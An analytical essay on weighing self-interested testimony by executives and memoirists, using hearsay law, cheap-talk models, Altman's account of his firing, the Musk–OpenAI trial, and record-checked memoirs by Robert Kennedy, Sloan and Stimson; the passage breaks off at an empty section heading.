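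In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a confession that mixed remarks incriminating the speaker with remarks that could help him. Police had stopped Reginald Harris in a rental car with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and later refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The trial court let a federal agent repeat Harris's statements, and Williamson was convicted. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the remarks that are themselves incriminating, because mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had invented parts of his first story, including a delivery to a rubbish container, and had withdrawn them the same day.

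The justices disagreed about how much of a statement like Harris's the exception covered. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought it could also cover neutral remarks made alongside a confession. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three colleagues, would have excluded everything Harris said. She reasoned that even his confession did him little harm, because the police already had the cocaine, so denial was hopeless, and he could hope for a shorter sentence by naming a bigger culprit.

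Executives' apologies often combine the same elements, as in "We moved too fast, and our competitors exploited it," which pairs a small admission with a larger accusation. The admission may make the speaker seem candid, so readers trust the accusation too. By O'Connor's reasoning they shouldn't, and a researcher should give each half its own likelihood ratio. If the press had already reported the haste, the admission is also weak evidence.

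Biblical scholars use a related test, the criterion of embarrassment: early Christians would not have invented stories that caused them difficulty, so those stories are probably true. An example is the baptism of Jesus by John the Baptist, which seemed to place Jesus below John and was a rite for the forgiveness of sins. Meier (1999), in *The Present State of the Third Quest for the Historical Jesus*, points out that this unease is visible in the gospels. Matthew adds a dialogue to explain the baptism, Luke reports John's imprisonment before briefly mentioning the baptism, and the Gospel of John leaves it out. Meier can therefore support the claim that early Christians found the story awkward by comparing how each writer handled it.

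Researchers can compare successive versions of a company's story. If a lab reports a failed safety test in its first announcement, shortens the passage in the next report and then drops it, the company probably came to regret the first mention. That mention deserves more weight than it would if the company had kept repeating it for years.

The standard objection to the criterion of embarrassment is that modern readers may misjudge what an author found embarrassing. Meier's example is the cry from the cross, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?" It looks like an admission of despair, but it is also the opening of Psalm 22, which Jewish Christians would have recognised as a venerable prayer of lament. Bible Odyssey's *Criterion of Embarrassment* makes a similar point about a story in which Jesus needs two attempts to heal a blind man with saliva. Whatever later writers thought of it,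 Mark seems to have valued the story as a parallel to the disciples, whose faith was also slow to develop. The argument over such criteria has lasted at least forty years, according to Keith (2016), in *Narratives of the Gospels Historical Jesus*.

A technology executive's boast can be mistaken for a confession. *Introduction to the Study of History* would treat a statement as going against its author's interest only when the historian knows exactly what effect the author wanted and which group he cared about. It warns against automatically trusting a Protestant who accuses other Protestants, since he may belong to a rival sect. Similarly, a former employee who criticises a lab may have belonged to a faction that lost an argument there. The criticism may still be right, but it did not necessarily go against the critic's interests.

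The criterion also leaves open why anyone would write down a story that really was embarrassing. Often they did so because too many people already knew it for them to leave it out. In that case, the earlier publicity is better evidence than the admission.

### Cheap talk and silence

Executives face no direct penalty for much of what they say in public, whether it is true or false. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences the decision of a less informed receiver. The sender is free to lie and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the receiver would choose. Crawford and Sobel found that the message can still carry information, but only coarsely, with the sender in effect revealing which of several ranges the truth falls in.

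In a standard example, a lab knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to give the lab a degree of freedom equal to the model's safety, and the lab wants 0.1 more than that. The lab can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the regulator believed it, the lab would do better by adding 0.1. But it can credibly say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The regulator responds with the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A lab whose model scores 0.2 would like 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". If the lab wanted 0.25 more freedom than the regulator did, no message would be credible.

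In the model, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that full honesty is possible when interests are identical, and that messages carry no information when interests are directly opposed. The example works only because the lab does not want unlimited freedom. A speaker who always wants the audience to think as well of him as possible would never say "low". When Altman testified at the 2026 trial, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. A dishonest chief executive would have said the same, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the argument for ignoring interested speakers is right in this case.

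Executives can seldom lie about specific events without risking consequences. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from situations where lying has no consequences to those where people can withhold information but cannot lie. A podcast remark about a company's values is close to the first end, while an audited financial statement is much nearer the second because a false one can lead to prosecution.

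Milgrom studied a salesman who can hide facts about his product from a buyer but cannot misstate them. Suppose the product has a grade from 1 to 10. A salesman with a 10 will show it. The buyer then knows that a silent salesman has at most a 9, so a salesman with a 9 does better by showing his, and the same reasoning applies to each lower grade in turn. Buyers therefore take silence to mean the worst grade, and every salesman with a better grade discloses it.

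This result depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes on corporate reporting, explains that silence no longer implies the worst when disclosure is costly or the manager may have no news. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the recipients were less sceptical than the theory assumes, at least without repeated feedback, and readers of executive memoirs get very little feedback.

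Legal advice is one of the most common reasons for silence, and it greatly weakens the inference that an executive has no good answer. Suppose that an executive who is free to speak would stay silent about an accusation with probability 0.2 if he had a good answer and 0.9 if he had none. His silence lowers the probability of a good answer from 0.50 to 0.18. If lawyers have told everyone at the company to say nothing, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.99, and his silence lowers it only to 0.49. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that Musk avoided elaborating on his own AI company, xAI, at the 2026 trial. He did so because SpaceX had acquired xAI and was in the quiet period before a public share offering, when securities rules limit what a company may say, so a reader should infer very little from his silence.

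A legal restriction explains an executive's silence only if it covered that person, subject, and period. A researcher can check when the restriction began and ended, whom it bound, and whether the executive spoke freely about closely related matters in the same period.

### Altman's "Reflections"

In January 2025 Altman, in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, looked back over OpenAI's nine years and gave several paragraphs to his dismissal. He had been back in charge for over a year. The post contains every kind of statement described above, often within a single paragraph:

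| What Altman wrote or left out | Kind of statement | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The board fired him "by surprise on a video call" and then published a post about it | Checkable event | Call logs, the directors' accounts, the time of the post |
| Weekly users grew from about 100 million to more than 300 million | Checkable event that flatters the company | Usage data given to investors |
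| He wishes he "had done things differently" | Cheap concession | Nothing, until he names an act |
| The episode was "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" | Cheap concession and a claim about motive | The directors' messages, and his own, from the weeks before |
| ChatGPT's success came as a surprise | Claim about past belief | OpenAI's internal forecasts from November 2022 |
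| The board's stated reason for firing him | Omission | The board's announcement |

Altman's claims about events are the strongest part of his account. He says he was in a hotel room in Las Vegas when the call came, which neither helps nor hurts him. *Introduction to the Study of History* treats incidental details like this as fairly safe, because even a false story needs a framework of true facts. Several directors were on the call and could have contradicted his account. He also says the firing surprised him, which is a claim about his state of mind. He had already said in January 2024 that it caught him "off guard" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*), but his own earlier statement isn't independent evidence. The board's behaviour is better support, since Murati learned of the plan only the night before and Microsoft had about a minute's notice.

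The user numbers are self-serving but still good evidence. OpenAI's investors see the company's data, and overstating its growth threefold would be serious. If Altman would publish the figure with probability 0.95 when it was roughly true and 0.02 when it was badly wrong, the likelihood ratio is about 48, and a researcher who initially gave the figure a 0.50 chance of being roughly true would raise that to 0.98. A flattering claim can therefore be stronger evidence than an admission. Altman had much the same motive for claiming, two paragraphs earlier in the post, that OpenAI has built "a stronger system of governance", but there is nothing comparable to check that claim against.

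In the line about "well-meaning people, myself included," Altman includes himself among the well-meaning as much as among those who failed, and he names nothing that he did, so it is a weaker admission of fault than it sounds. A reinstated chief executive might write that sentence with probability 0.6 if his conduct had given the board good reason to act and 0.5 if it had not. On those figures, the sentence would raise the probability that the board had good reason from 0.5 to about 0.55. Altman also writes that he learned the importance of a board with diverse viewpoints and broad experience, which Fast Company Middle East took to imply that the old board lacked the perspective to run a company like OpenAI. His admission of shared failure gives that criticism no extra support.

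Altman made a more damaging admission that same week. In an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek he said he had had issues with "various board members" and that they disliked "the way that I tried to get them off the board". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #10* and treats it as the most important thing Altman said. Altman was admitting to a specific act against more than one director, which gave them a grievance that his critics could use. Few chief executives would say this if they had never tried to remove a director, so the likelihood ratio is high. But Altman's claim that he was responding to what he saw as conflicts of interest and bad behaviour serves him, so it needs separate evidence. Mowshowitz infers that Altman probably lied to directors about one another, but the admission does not establish that either.

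The interview also makes the post's vague regret about not having "done things differently" more specific. Altman said in the interview, but not in the post, that when two directors called him on the Saturday to discuss his return, he demanded that the whole board resign, and that he wished he had taken a different approach.

Altman's account of the directors' motives seems generous. He said in the interview that they had fired him out of "misplaced but genuine conviction" about the dangers of advanced AI. He was not simply being polite, since he also accused them of "real deception" during the weekend's negotiations. Yet this explanation suits him very well, because it implies that they fired him out of fear of AI and not because of how he had treated them. The board had complained about his conduct, saying that he was not consistently candid with it. His generous reading of their motives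 therefore should not count as a statement against his interest. What the directors wrote to each other before the firing would be much better evidence.

Altman's surprise at ChatGPT's success needs similar care. Hindsight tends to erase surprise, so a memory of it would normally deserve some credit. But one complaint against him was that he had not told the board about the launch in advance. In the interview he said that he remembered this differently, and that he definitely had not presented ChatGPT as something that would be "a huge deal". If nobody expected much from the launch, he had less reason to tell the directors about it, so he had a motive to say he was surprised, though he may well have been.

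The post mentions that the board published an announcement but does not say what was in it. Rogelberg (2025) supplied the missing phrase, "consistently candid", in a report on the post the next day, *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*. Altman chose to leave the phrase out. He had room for a long footnote thanking two friends who had helped him that weekend, the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Legal caution is not a good explanation, although Musk's lawsuit was under way, because Altman answered a question about the phrase in the interview. Still, most people would not repeat an accusation against themselves in an anniversary post, even if they had a good answer to it. If Altman would omit it with probability 0.9 when it was fair and 0.75 when it was unfair, the omission would raise the probability that it was fair from 0.5 to only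 about 0.55.

### Musk as a narrator

Altman's opponents also have interests, and Musk has more than most. He co-founded OpenAI, sued it and runs a competitor. A researcher who discounts Altman's account of OpenAI's founding because Altman profits from the company should discount Musk's account in a similar way.

Musk's interests do not make his complaint false, since OpenAI did begin as a nonprofit and did restructure to raise capital. His account of his own motives is less reliable. He testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He risked little by acknowledging this, since it was public knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle he had just stated. OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever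 someone else was in control. Savitt was paid to suggest this, so it is no better as evidence than Musk's version. What Musk wrote about profit and safety while he still thought he might control OpenAI would be a better test. If he had volunteered on the stand that he would have accepted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control, that would have been strong evidence, because the statement would have been against his interest.

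Musk's views on OpenAI's safety practices have a more basic weakness. When Savitt asked what he knew about the company's safety protocols, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe, an argument from principle that requires no knowledge of what OpenAI's staff did. Langlois and Seignobos held that critics can reject a statement outright if its author could have had no information about the matter. Self-interest, by contrast, only lowers a claim's weight. Musk also joked when Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a lab reports a model's risks and test results. He may not have recognised the term, or he may have been trying to annoy opposing counsel.

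Altman's testimony about Musk should be sorted the same way. Altman said that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. Proposals for a stake or a merger usually leave emails and drafts, so Musk's lawyers could easily have exposed a false claim about them. The claim about the children may rest on a private conversation. It is memorable, makes an opponent look bad and would be hard to disprove, so it deserves much less weight without a second source.

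Some of Musk's own stories have this problem too. He testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. That was a good question, but asking it does not show that nobody had. White House visitor logs could confirm the meeting, but a researcher would need a briefing note or another attendee's recollection to learn what it was about.

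## Memoirs that were later checked against the records

Researchers can seldom get the briefing note that would confirm or refute a story like Musk's about Obama. Occasionally, though, the papers or tapes behind a famous account become available, and historians can check it claim by claim. They have done this with accounts by Robert Kennedy, Alfred Sloan of General Motors and Henry Stimson, the wartime head of the US War Department. With Honda's arrival in the United States, executives' recollections instead corrected an account that consultants had inferred from market data.

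### Robert Kennedy and the missile crisis tapes

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy spent thirteen days deciding how to respond. He consulted a group of advisers known as ExComm, which included his brother Robert, the attorney general. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, came out in 1969, the year after his assassination. It presents him as urging restraint and backing a naval blockade when others wanted to bomb. Most participants did not know that the president was taping the meetings.

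Sheldon Stern listened to the tapes in the early 1980s, when he was historian at the John F. Kennedy Library, and he expected them to bear the memoir out. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* he takes its claims one at a time. Among them are these:

| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | What Stern found |
|---|---|
| Kennedy supported the blockade favoured by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary | Kennedy went on pressing for an invasion after 18 October, and later revived the idea of bombing the missile sites |
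| In the first five days the group spent more time on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else | Kennedy did raise the comparison with Pearl Harbor, but the subject never dominated |
| Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, often could not attend | Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
| The president had ordered American missiles out of Turkey some time before | He had discussed removing them but never gave the order |
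| Kennedy proposed ignoring the Soviet demand to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba | The president overrode nearly all his advisers and accepted the trade in secret |

The memoir's basic chronology is accurate, including the blockade, the two conflicting letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Kennedy's private meeting with the Soviet ambassador on the night of 27 October. The book is unreliable on Kennedy's own position and on the secret trade. The error about the trade was deliberate rather than a failure of memory. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who prepared the book for publication, admitted at a conference in 1989 that Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had removed the references because it was still secret.

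A contemporaneous record also misled a careful historian. Arthur Schlesinger, who had special access to Robert Kennedy's papers, found a remark from 16 October warning that bombing the sites would "kill an awful lot of people" and concluded that Kennedy had been a dove from the start. On the tape, Kennedy makes the remark while arguing that bombing was too weak a response and that the United States should invade. The quotation was genuine, but Schlesinger could not hear what came next because the tapes were still closed. According to History News Network, historians generally took Robert Kennedy for the leading dove until the government declassified the recordings in the late 1990s.

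Stern's verdict that Robert Kennedy was "confrontational and hawkish" from the first day to the last goes a little too far. The president recorded only his own meetings, and the advisers also met without him at the State Department. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took minutes there on 19 October. They show Kennedy objecting that a sneak attack was not in the American tradition, but also arguing that it would be better to face the Soviet threat and eliminate it now. Stern also disputes Kennedy's claim about McNamara by quoting McNamara's calls for a full invasion, but the minutes of 20 October show McNamara arguing for the blockade. Kennedy may have been right that McNamara came to support the blockade, even if he got the day wrong.

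The best-known story about the memoir's purpose is weaker evidence than the tapes. Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide who read a draft in 1964, supposedly told Robert Kennedy that he had thought John F. Kennedy was president during the crisis. Robert, then running for the Senate, supposedly replied, "He's not running, and I am." Stern's source is a 2011 conversation with another former White House staff member, and he also gives a version in which Robert replied that Jack wouldn't mind.

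### Alfred Sloan and General Motors

Sloan was president or chairman of General Motors for more than thirty years. His book *My Years with General Motors* (1964) became a business classic. It credits much of GM's success to the organisation he and Pierre du Pont built in the 1920s, which business scholars call the multidivisional form. Divisions such as Chevrolet and Buick make daily decisions about their own cars, while headquarters sets long-term policy and allocates money. The separation matters because a division head who helps allocate money may favour his own division. Sloan endorsed this separation and called GM's departures from it "exceptions".

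Robert Freeland, a sociologist, at first saw no reason to doubt Alfred Sloan's account of General Motors' structure, since the historian Alfred Chandler and the management writer Peter Drucker seemed to describe much the same one. For *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, he went through the business papers of executives at GM and the chemical company Du Pont, along with GM's internal memos, many of which had become available because the US government sued both companies under antitrust law in 1949. He found that the textbook structure had existed only briefly in the 1920s and did not return until 1958.

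In between, division managers took part in planning and in allocating money. Sloan fought for this arrangement against Du Pont, which owned about a quarter of GM's voting stock and wanted the managers out. In June 1945 he wrote to Walter Carpenter, Du Pont's president, about the committee that approved GM's policy and spending. Every division was represented on it, directly or indirectly, and Sloan said he could not conceive of a more scientific way to apply the whole organisation's ability to a problem. The letter is hard to reconcile with his memoir, which treats such arrangements as lapses.

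Sloan's account of how the divisions and headquarters came into being holds up, as do GM's decades of high profits. But the records don't support the book's claim of continuity between 1925 and 1960, or its account of Sloan's side in a long argument that it plays down. His explanation of GM's success also looks doubtful, since GM did best under the mixed arrangement and its long decline began after 1958. But Freeland notes that Volkswagen and other foreign makers were taking small-car buyers from GM by the mid-1950s, so the reorganisation can't be the whole cause of the decline.

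Sloan may have been sincere. Freeland observed that when Sloan and other executives left management but stayed on the board, they began agreeing with the outside owners and even repudiated positions they had held as managers. Sloan finished the book while he was in that position, so it may fairly state what he believed around 1960 but be a poor guide to what he wanted in 1945. Golden found the same error among chief executives after only two years.

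John McDonald, a journalist at *Fortune*, wrote the book for Sloan, and Chandler was a research assistant on it. Chandler's agreement with Sloan is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from someone who had not worked on the book, though his detailed work covered the early 1920s, when the textbook structure did exist. McDonald (2003) recounts in *A Ghost's Memoir* that GM gave permission for the book, then tried to stop it just before its planned publication in October 1959 because it feared that some of the material could become evidence in an antitrust case. The book came out in 1964, after a lawsuit.

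GM's alarm is a reason to take the documents in the book seriously, because a company would hardly fear evidence it thought worthless, but it doesn't support Sloan's interpretation of them. McDonald's book is also a retrospective account, by a man with a grievance and a claim to authorship. O'Brien (2002), reviewing its first edition, noted that McDonald presents himself as the real author of Sloan's memoir, but thought it more accurate to credit a group of more than twenty people.

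### Henry Stimson and the atomic bomb

In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in *Harper's Magazine*, Stimson (1947) explained how the United States had come to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He called his account "an exact description of our thoughts and actions", based on the records and his "clear recollection". A study that the U.S. Army (1957) reprinted still described the article as the first authoritative explanation.

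The article was a group effort to respond to John Hersey's "Hiroshima", a report on six survivors that had filled an issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of the committee that had recommended using the bomb, worried that such writing would distort history and asked for a reply under Stimson's name. Mother Jones' *A Magazine Story Opened Eyes to Hiroshima's Horror* (2020) describes what followed. McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's former aide Harvey Bundy, collected drafts from his father, from General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and from two others. Conant then insisted on removing the officials' discussions about letting Japan keep its emperor. Stimson told a friend that he had rarely had "so much doubt at the last minute" about a paper. *Seizing the contested terrain of early nuclear history* (1993), by the historian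 Barton Bernstein, had already examined how Stimson, Conant and their allies put their case together.

The procedural parts of the article hold up well. Stimson lists the members of the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, and says that it recommended using the weapon soon, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by houses. The committee's minutes for 31 May 1945 match his account of the target and the lack of warning, according to *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009). But Stimson also wrote that the committee "carefully considered" a demonstration in an uninhabited area. "Carefully" is generous, since the members discussed the idea informally over lunch and into the start of the afternoon session.

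Stimson's account of his reasons is less reliable. On 29 May he met other senior officials to discuss softening the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, and he advised waiting. He later said this was because American troops were in difficulty on Okinawa and a concession might have looked weak. Malloy compared this explanation with accounts written at the time, none of which mentions Okinawa. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, recorded only "certain military reasons, not divulged". The fighting on Okinawa was public knowledge, so nobody needed to keep it secret. In his diary, Stimson called the meeting "awkward" because he could not discuss the bomb in front of some of those present, although he thought it would govern the whole question.

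The diary is strong evidence of the real obstacle, since Stimson wrote it before he had a bombing to defend. It doesn't confirm the suspicion of one of Grew's friends that Stimson wanted the war to go on long enough to try the weapon. He wrote to General George Marshall the next day in favour of dropping the demand for unconditional surrender, and Malloy argues that Stimson expected to return to the subject once the bomb was closer to ready.

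The article also says that the bomb had to shock the emperor and his military advisers into surrender. Malloy found that the committee talked on 31 May about making a psychological impression on Japanese civilians, but found no sign that it discussed how this would influence the government. He thinks the minutes are too brief to show why Stimson, who had repeatedly objected to killing civilians, accepted a city as the target.

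Stimson's most famous claim is that he "was informed" that invading Japan might cause over a million American casualties. Later writers often report this as a million deaths, as Mother Jones does, but casualties include the wounded. Historians have argued for decades over whether such figures existed in 1945 or whether officials inflated them afterwards. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* summarises the dispute. In May 1945 former president Herbert Hoover sent President Truman a memorandum warning of 500,000 to a million American deaths. Bernstein maintained that there was no proof Truman had seen it, but in 2003 D. M. Giangreco, an editor at *Military Review*, reported papers showing that Truman had read it and asked his senior advisers for written comments.

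According to History News Network, neither Grew nor Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, disputed the casualty estimate in his reply. This is weak support for the estimate, because they were answering a proposal about surrender terms and neither was a military planner. On 18 June Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, gave him something closer to a forecast. Leahy said the 35 percent casualty rate on Okinawa was a good guide to the first landing, for which Marshall gave a force of 766,700. Multiplying the two gives about 268,000 dead, wounded and missing for the first of two planned invasions. High estimates therefore reached Truman before Hiroshima, and Stimson did not simply invent his figure, but it is doubtful that his figure was the planners' best estimate.

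Stimson's article also helps answer whether casualty estimates decided anything. He wrote that from 1941 to 1945 he never heard any responsible official suggest that the United States should not use the bomb. Malloy found in the archives that officials argued about where, when and how to use it, but he found no evidence that they considered whether to use it. The records therefore support the article's admission that everyone took the bomb's use for granted better than they support its more famous account of a choice between the bomb and an invasion.

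Conant's cut was also incomplete. The narrative of the 1947 article avoided the question of the emperor, but the article reprinted Stimson's memorandum to Truman of 2 July 1945, which recommended telling the Japanese that they might keep a constitutional monarchy under the same dynasty. Stimson later conceded in his memoirs that a different line on the emperor might have ended the war sooner. Four decades after the article, McGeorge Bundy suggested in his own book that the government's deliberations had begun too late and been too narrow, according to The New York Review of Books.

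### Honda in America

British firms' share of the American motorcycle market fell from about half in 1959 to 9 percent in 1973. The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group what could be done. Its 1975 report attributed the success of Honda and other Japanese makers to a deliberate strategy of building market share to raise production volumes, which cut their costs. Business schools taught that Honda had won through planning.

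On 10 September 1982, Richard Pascale, who taught at Stanford, met the six Japanese executives responsible for Honda's entry into the US market. He published their story in *Perspectives on Strategy* (1984). Kihachiro Kawashima, who had led the American operation, said that they had no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in the United States. Japan's finance ministry let them take only $250,000, of which $110,000 was in cash. They hoped to sell large motorcycles, but these soon leaked oil and broke their clutches on long American roads. The staff ran errands around Los Angeles on Honda's 50cc Supercub, and people kept asking about it. The executives had feared that selling it would hurt their image, and they began selling it in earnest only after the large motorcycles failed.

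The management scholar Henry Mintzberg used this story as evidence that companies discover their strategies by trying things. The story is good evidence that the consultants had read a plan into an outcome. The executives did not claim the foresight that people in their position usually claim, and much of what they described left traces, such as the currency permit, the shipments and the redesigned clutch.

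The six Honda executives were also speaking 23 years later, at the headquarters of a company that had succeeded. By 1982 Honda had little to lose by admitting that it had muddled through, and a story of persistence on a tiny budget was also flattering. Because the executives spoke together, they may have settled on one version of events. Andrew Mair, in *Learning from Honda* (1999), objected that scholars on both sides had chosen the parts of Honda's history that suited their theories. Pascale's own article includes figures that support the consultants' explanation. Honda sold 285,000 motorcycles in 1959, of which 168,000 were Supercubs, so it already had the volume that the consultants stressed before its Los Angeles office had sold many motorcycles.

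Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, defended it on the grounds that the government had asked what British firms should do next, not for a history of how Honda had succeeded. A report can correctly explain why a competitor's costs are low while misstating or omitting what the competitor intended. The interviews corrected the account of Honda's intentions but did not refute its cost advantage.

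### Which claims held up

These accounts left out dissent more regularly than anything else. Kennedy's book describes Rusk as often absent, but Rusk was the one adviser who openly challenged Kennedy's aggressive proposals. Sloan presented a decades-long struggle as a settled principle with a few lapses. Conant had the argument over the emperor cut from Stimson's article. Groves later described a clash with Stimson on 30 May 1945 mainly as a disagreement about bombing Kyoto, but in the memo he sent straight after the meeting, he wrote that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets". An author has little reason to preserve an opponent's case, and a ghostwriter or company lawyer has even less. A researcher who wants to know what an AI lab's leaders disagreed about should therefore look early for the person the account leaves out, and for whatever that person wrote at the time.

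Claims about motive and credit were nearly as unreliable, and a single claim often covers both. Kennedy's supposed restraint explained his conduct and also gave him credit for the outcome. Claims about foresight varied more. Stimson's article gave the committee a clearer idea of how the bomb would produce surrender than its minutes support, but in Honda's case outsiders attributed foresight to the company and insiders denied having any.

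Memoirs were more accurate about the order of events, who was present and what procedure was followed. Committees keep minutes, letters carry dates, and many people remember who was in the room. Memoirists also have less reason to distort these details, which do less for their reputations. Even so, Kennedy misdescribed Rusk's attendance, though Stern's count covers only the recorded meetings, and John Dean misdated one of Nixon's most important remarks. A mistake about procedure deserves special attention when it leaves out a rival or changes who knew something first.

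These cases don't give an error rate, because historians checked the accounts only after somebody disputed them or unusually good records came to light. If one memoir in twenty were badly wrong and historians published detailed comparisons only when they found trouble, every published comparison would concern a bad memoir. The ranking of claims by accuracy is a little more reliable than the overall level of error, since it compares statements within the same accounts. But critics spend their time on disputed motives and seldom check undisputed dates, so some wrong dates have probably gone unnoticed. To measure the error rate, someone would have to draw a sample of executives' memoirs before reading any criticism of them and check every statement that can be checked.

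### Using autobiographies and company archives

Management researchers rarely use leaders' autobiographies. In *Autobiographies in Organizational Research* (2016), Blake Mathias and Anne Smith argue for using them as one of several sources checked against each other. Few chief executives will give a researcher days of interviews, but an autobiography may cover a whole career and remains available for others to check. Autobiographies are well suited to studying how leaders see themselves or what they think a good leader does. Their explanations of why a company made a particular decision are claims that still need to be tested.

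Books like Sloan's also contain older documents, which should be assessed separately from the recollections around them. The July 1945 memorandum that Stimson reprints is a contemporaneous record, though his article is not. An author still chooses which documents to include and may shorten them. Stimson marked his cuts and said that he had removed one official's name, so a researcher can check the original to see what is missing. A colleague's email quoted in a memoir without its date or the messages before and after it is much harder to evaluate, as Schlesinger's mistake about Kennedy shows.

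The next step is usually to check the company's archive, but somebody has selected its contents too. Publishers Weekly's review of David Farber's biography *Sloan Rules* reports that Sloan left no private papers and that GM destroyed his corporate ones. Freeland could still read what Sloan thought in 1945 because Du Pont executives kept the letters he sent them. The files from the antitrust suit were also biased, since government lawyers wanted documents about Du Pont's influence over GM and had little reason to ask for anything else. Stephanie Decker argues more generally in *The Silence of the Archives* (2013) that researchers should study how a company's archive came to hold what it does and what its gaps mean.

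Even a complete file can mislead if a document in it is misdated. A handwritten note by Robert Kennedy urging that "if we go in we go in hard" was filed under 16 October, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis. Stern redated it to 27 October because it refers to a nine o'clock evening meeting and to a call-up of air reserves that the advisers discussed that night. The new date changes the note from an early reaction into evidence that Kennedy was still ready for a large attack just after his private meeting with the Soviet ambassador.

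AI labs keep most of their early records as chat messages and shared documents. Staff can edit or delete these, and some companies erase them on a schedule. A historian who finds no objection to a release in the files a lab shares needs to know how long the lab kept its messages, who chose the files and whether anyone who objected has copies.

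## Counting sources: shared informants and unnamed insiders

Researchers who can't see a lab's files depend on what insiders have told journalists, lawyers and one another, and they are more confident when several accounts agree. One allegation is that Altman misled a colleague about whether a new model needed a safety review. By the summer of 2026, it had appeared in a memo by OpenAI's chief scientist, testimony from a former executive and a former director, the work of two journalists who had interviewed hundreds of people between them, and many news stories. Nearly all of these accounts go back to one person, Mira Murati.

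### What agreement is worth

Sources can agree and still be independent, since honest witnesses to the same meeting will agree on much of it. A better test of independence is whether an error in one account would probably appear in the others.

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on a claim, and an insider would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. One such statement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three journalists each rely on a different insider, and the insiders' statements are independent given the truth or falsehood of the claim, the ratios multiply to 64 and the probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.98. If all three journalists spoke to the same insider, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability can't rise above 0.8, because all three reports would repeat that insider's story whether or not it was true. The extra reports only make it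 more certain that the insider really said it.

Usually a reader doesn't know which situation applies. With the same numbers, this is how the result changes with the chance that one informant stands behind all three reports:

| Chance of a single shared informant | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 0.98 |
| 10 percent | 20 | 0.95 |
| 25 percent | 10 | 0.91 |
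| 50 percent | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| Certain | 4 | 0.80 |

Suspecting even a one-in-ten chance that all three reporters relied on the same insider cuts the combined ratio by more than two-thirds. Three separate insiders would all make the same false claim less than 1 percent of the time, but a single shared insider would mislead all three reporters 20 percent of the time. If the claim is false, a shared informant is therefore the most likely reason that all three repeat it.

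Adding more reports doesn't solve the problem. With the same one-in-ten suspicion, ten reports that all agree would leave the researcher's confidence at 0.90, lower than three would. The insiders in this example fail to report a true claim a fifth of the time, so ten independent insiders would rarely all report it, and unanimity suggests a common source. A few hazy or dissenting accounts among the ten would be more reassuring than full agreement.

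People can also be wrong together without sharing an informant. The signatures of 747 OpenAI employees on the letter demanding Altman's return were not 747 separate judgements on whether he had been honest. Most of the signers can't have seen the evidence, they were watching one another sign, and some signed for other reasons. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at the company, testified in 2026 that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Business Insider reported her testimony in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, which other sites have reposted.

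Copying among news outlets is easier to spot. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* is an extract from that same Business Insider report, so the two count as one source. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, credits The Verge and a reporter's social media post for most of what she says about Murati's evidence. When a writer gives no credit, a shared mistake can reveal the copying. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Murati recalled that Musk was "creating chaos" among top executives. The name should almost certainly be Altman, since Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, after Musk had left its board. Any outlet that repeats the mistake probably took it from Bloomberg.

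### Where Sutskever's memo came from

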